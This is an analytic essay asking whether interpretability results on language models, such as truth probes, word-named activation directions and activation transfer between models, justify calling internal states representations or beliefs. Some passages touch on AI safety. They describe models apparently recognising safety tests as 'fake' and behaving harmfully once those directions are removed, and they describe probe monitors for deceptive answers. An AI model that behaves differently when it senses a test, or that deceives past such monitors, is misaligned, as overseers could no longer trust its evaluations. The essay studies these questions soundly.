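If the word "represents" leads readers to expect more than an experiment has shown, we can remove it from published findings and see what information the findings lose. Probes for truth are a good first case because researchers have described them in strongly mental terms and have also intervened on the states the probes detect.

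### Probes for truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave language models simple true and false statements about cities, animals, chemical elements and other topics. They trained a small network to predict from a model's activations whether each statement was true, then tested it on a topic left out of its training. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, their paper on the work, describes the project as extracting the model's "internal belief", as Williams and colleagues note.

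Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe without telling it which statements were true. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a probe whose outputs for the pair, p and q, made

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

as small as possible. The first term is small when p and q add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But truth isn't the only property that a statement has when its negation lacks it. "Most people would agree with this" behaves in almost the same way, and Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that nothing in the method favours truth over such rivals.

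Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on plain statements and tested them on statements containing "not". The probes often did little better than guessing. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this failure by finding that true and false statements differed along two directions in several language models. True statements had higher values than false ones along the first direction whatever their form, but this order reversed along the second when the statements contained a negation.

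Suppose that the first direction has the value t and the second has the value u:

| Statement | t | u |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | 1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 |

A simple probe takes the average activations for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones. If we train it on the two plain statements, the difference is (2, 4), so the probe's score is 2t + 4u. "Paris is not in France" then scores 6, and the probe labels it true. It gets both negated statements wrong because its score depends mostly on u, which tracks whether the two places belong together. If we train it on all four statements, the values of u cancel out, so the difference is (2, 0) and the probe labels every statement correctly.

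Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark answered Levinstein and Herrmann's worries about generalisation and use. To test generalisation, they built new sets of statements, including negated ones. To test use, they asked a model to label statements as true or false and changed its activations along a probe's direction. Adding the direction could move the answer for a false statement towards "true", and subtracting it could do the reverse. Directions from the simple probe above had larger effects than those from a standard probe, although the two probes classified statements about equally well.

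### One finding in three versions

We can describe Marks and Tegmark's kind of result in at least three ways.

| Version | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model represents the sentence as false" | The same state affects other tasks that depend on whether the sentence is true, such as drawing conclusions from it. When the state is wrong, these tasks go wrong in matching ways | The other tasks don't depend on the state, or the state follows a rival property, such as popularity, when the two come apart |
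| "Moving the activation along this direction changes the answer" | The same change has the same effect in this model, on prompts of the kind tested | The effect doesn't recur on such prompts |
| The second version, plus a stated gloss: "we call this the truth direction because it separates true from false statements of these kinds" | Everything the second version predicts, and the same separation among new statements of those kinds | Anything that refutes the second version, or a failure to separate new statements of those kinds |

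The first version could be wrong in the most ways. Failure on negated statements would be strong evidence against it, would not affect the second version, and would refute the third only if the stated kinds included negations. The first version is therefore worth keeping as a hypothesis, because it leads to experiments that the second does not, but the evidence for the second is not enough to justify publishing the first. Even the second version needs a control. If a random direction of the same length had the same effect, the second version would still be true, but the effect would not be specific to this direction.

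The third version makes its extra predictions because of the correlation it states, not because it uses the word "truth", so we could add more kinds of statement and more tasks until it predicted nearly everything the first version does. The two versions would still differ when another label fitted the results equally well. Someone who asserts the first version has to say that only one of the labels is correct, while Egan would let the purpose of the study decide between them.

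Herrmann and Levinstein's later *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets four conditions for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity requires a model to mark truth in the same way across subjects. A model with one direction for geography and an unrelated one for arithmetic could be accurate in both subjects and still fail this condition. We can test all four conditions without the word "belief". Accuracy is a correlation, coherence and uniformity are relations among a probe's outputs, and an intervention tests use. Burns's method trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, so finding this kind of coherence in the probe's outputs is poor evidence that the language model is coherent.

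Herrmann and Levinstein add that the better a state meets these conditions, "the more helpful it is to think of the representation as belief-like". A deflationist could accept that claim as written.

In 2025 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues suggested why a network trained only to predict text might separate true statements from false ones. False statements tend to occur near other false statements. For example, a page that says the Earth is flat is more likely than most to say that nobody has landed on the Moon. A model that can detect earlier falsehoods can therefore better predict what comes next. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text with this pattern. The model first memorised individual facts and later separated true statements from false ones along a direction. This explanation adds a function to the correlation by identifying what training might have rewarded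 the state for doing.

### Directions named after words

Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.), uses representational terms even in its title. Global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of consciousness, holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something similar. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work by contrasting a deliberate plan about where to go shopping with the brain's unnoticed control of posture.

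Their method measures how a small change in the activations at one layer, h, changes the network's final activations at the same token and later ones. It averages the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Combining J with the weights that turn final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce "spider" now or later. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt. For example, a change that raised the score for "spider" by 3 in one prompt but lowered it by 1 and 2 in two others would average to zero.

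The names of these directions therefore come from their effects on output. That a state is about spiders is a further claim, and the paper's evidence for such claims varies:

| Result | Claim about content |
|---|---|
| The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers exchanged the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions, it answered "6" | The model had inferred that the animal was a spider and used this to reach the answer |
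| The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. During the copying, "orange" scored highest at several layers | The model was holding the fruit in mind |
| In some safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" scored highly, and removing such directions sometimes brought out harmful behaviour | The model had recognised that the situation was a test |

The spider result is the best supported of the three. Across fifty prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such exchanges produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate words took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than exchanging the answers, so the model seems to have used the intermediate step before it had the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction simply contains some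 of the direction for "8". The only evidence in the citrus example is a readout.

The claim about tests goes furthest beyond its evidence. Gurnee and colleagues concede that their method yields a collection of words without showing how they fit together. A high score for "fake" might mean that the search results are fake, that the user is a fake, or that the model is about to write something fake. Williams and colleagues distinguish representing an object or property from representing a whole proposition, and believing a proposition from intending to make it true. A list of words isn't enough to draw either distinction. Intervening on "fake" shows that the direction affects behaviour, but not which of the three claims, if any, the model has accepted.

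Another experiment used passages whose language was obvious but never named. After a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the values for "Spanish" and "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Saying simply that the model represented the passage as French would therefore be misleading. The causal description avoids this problem by specifying that the swap affected reports and inferences but not continuation. A realist can be equally precise by saying that one state misrepresents the language while other states carry the right information, but only after the experiment has separated the states by their effects.

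The researchers also tested whether several operations use the same direction. In prompts about France's capital, language and continent, they swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction, and the model answered correctly for China each time. This resembles the shared states in Evans's language of a hundred sentences. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps put the expected answer first, and 101 did so at double strength. Swaps worked badly for numbers, perhaps because the model computes with them elsewhere or because its states for numbers don't match the directions for number words. We can describe the successes without mentioning content by saying, for example, that after the swap the model answered as it would have if the prompt had named China.

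Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and their replies are collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe the exchanges as swapping "conscious contents", an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Patrick Butlin and three co-authors are more cautious. They find strong evidence that some states are available for report and reasoning in a way that others aren't, but less evidence that these states form a unified stream, or a workspace of the kind the theory describes. They also point out that the method is designed to find directions with large effects on output, so the wide influence of these directions is less surprising than it seems.

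Butlin and co-authors doubt that the directions match the model's real units. The vocabulary has separate tokens for "Dog", "dog" and "chien", but the model might use one internal state for all three. It might also have a state for "sheepdog" without having a token for it. This problem concerns vehicles, so it remains after we delete every claim about content.

### A claim limited to vehicles

The preprint *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) describes moving activations from one language model into another through a small network trained to translate between them. It explicitly claims to transfer only a vehicle, not meaning. In one successful trial, the source model had received the question "What is the square of 9?" and the target model wrote about the area of a triangle.

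The restraint is admirable, but the evidence is weak. Injected activations had the intended effect in only one of three pairs of models. In that pair, they worked in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none in the control. After correction for testing three pairs, the p-value was 0.047. The 30 trials came from ten questions with three runs each, so as few as three questions could have produced all seven successes. The models were also small, and AI agents ran the experiments, analysed the data and drafted the text under the direction of a single human author.

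Even a better result would leave open whether the same vehicle had moved from one model to the other. The two models have different activation spaces, so the target receives a translation of the source's activation pattern. The small network learned this translation from the activations that both models produced for the same sentences. Calling the original and the translated pattern the same vehicle therefore depends on matching states by what they correlate with.

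### What survives

Descriptions of circuits can be restated without representational terms, because they specify which components affect which others. So can steering results, which measure how much a given intervention changes the output, and predictions about interventions, including quite surprising ones.

Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They didn't train it on the uninterrupted answers, but its dishonesty score on a test of fabrication fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 directions named after words such as "honestly" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model left its score at 0.25.

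This result does not require any direction to be about honesty. But the researchers chose the directions partly by the meanings of English words, and they got the idea for the experiment from the thought that a model reasons with what it is ready to say. Someone who avoided such descriptions might never have tried the experiment. As Egan argued about place cells, a description can help researchers make a discovery without being part of what they discover.

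### What may be lost

Representational terms seem to give us a standard of error that doesn't depend on behaviour. Suppose a truth direction takes its "false" value for a true sentence, but a fault in a later layer reverses the effect, so the model still answers "true". The answer is correct, yet something inside the model seems to have gone wrong. Correlations alone can't justify that judgement, but we can also attribute a function to the state, as Dretske did. Training gave the state its role because it usually distinguished true statements from false ones, and here it failed to do so. We can therefore keep most of the standard without using the word "misrepresentation".

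We still have to decide which correlation gave the state its role. On Ravfogel's proposal, training may have reinforced the state because it detected text likely to contain more falsehoods. If the state takes its "false" value for a true sentence on a page of conspiracy theories, it has failed to track truth but succeeded in tracking unreliable text. Calling it the truth direction hides this question, while stating its function requires addressing it. Experimenters could investigate this by placing true sentences in unreliable documents and false ones in reliable documents.

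We can compare models without saying that both represent truth. Their activation lists may have different lengths, so we can't ask whether they contain the same direction, but we can say that each has a state which separates the same statements and affects its answers in the same way. This description is more informative because it lets us report, for instance, that the two states separate the same statements about geography but not about arithmetic. It also lets us report how similar the states are separately from how each model uses them. In Cárdenas Piepereit's experiments, for example, translated activations picked out the right question 45 to 50% of the time in two pairs of models that showed no effect on generated text.

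Williams and colleagues argue for representational explanation partly by appeal to a system's success. On their view, content concerns conditions outside the system and makes sense of the causal interactions between vehicles. A list of causes can show that a state named "spider" led to the answer "8", but explaining why the answer was right also requires the fact that spiders have eight legs. The second version in our table can't provide that fact because it mentions only activations and outputs.

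Correlations and functions can explain the model's success without representational terms, much as they did in Egan's explanation of Marr's filter. The state occurs with descriptions of spiders, later layers use it to favour "8", and spiders have eight legs. To explain success on a new description, we also need a reason to expect the first correlation to hold there. That reason would come from an account of how the model recognises spiders from varied descriptions, not from calling the state a representation. Avoiding the term mostly just makes the explanation longer, though that matters when an explanation has twenty steps.

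The greatest practical loss from dropping representational terms might be the claim that a model is saying something it internally treats as false. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deceptive answers. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, though they still considered it inadequate as a robust defence. Such a monitor needs only a reliable correlation. When it flags a response, we can say, without mentioning belief, that the model produced a sentence while in a state that usually accompanies false statements, and that this state also controls its answers about whether such statements are true.

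This description is weaker than the claim that the model lied. Williams and colleagues report a standard definition on which liars assert something they don't believe, and another on which deceivers intend to cause a false belief. A model writing a novel may produce a false sentence while its truth direction has the "false" value, but it isn't lying. To distinguish fiction from lying, a researcher needs evidence about what the model is doing with the sentence as well as how it classifies it. Some of that evidence may again consist of correlations and functions. But if we deny that any state could amount to belief or intention, we can't accuse the model of lying in this sense, however good the probe is. We could instead define deception by its effect on users, but then we could establish that the model had deceived someone without looking inside it.

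### Theories of representation for networks trained on human text

Williams and colleagues want interpretability researchers to borrow from philosophical theories of content. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, raises doubts about how well those theories transfer. It considers whether the best theories of representation in animals apply to current AI systems unchanged, whether they apply with important changes, or whether AI systems need substantially different theories.

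According to the abstract, the first option is unpromising for two reasons. Most leading theories require causal contact with the world, and these networks learn almost entirely from texts and photographs made by people. The theories also usually require natural selection, and it isn't clear that training is the sort of learning that could replace it. The second option requires showing that contact through human products is enough for a state to be about the world. Otherwise, the network's states would represent only how certain people represent things. A truth direction would then track what people in the training data treat as true, which is one of the alternatives that Levinstein and Herrmann raised.

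Indirect contact alone doesn't seem fatal. Most people know about Napoleon only from texts and pictures, and their beliefs are still about Napoleon. However, they came to those texts with a lot of direct experience, so the comparison doesn't show that a system could learn from texts alone. If the new theory in the third option also relies on causal relations and selection, it may turn out to be the second option after all. If it relies on something quite different, researchers lose part of their reason for applying the methods of cognitive science to networks.

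The doubt about selection also affects the attempt to do without representation, because our substitutes for error and for explanations of success both assume that training gives internal states functions. If it can't, those substitutes fail along with the theories of content, leaving only the correlations and the results of interventions.
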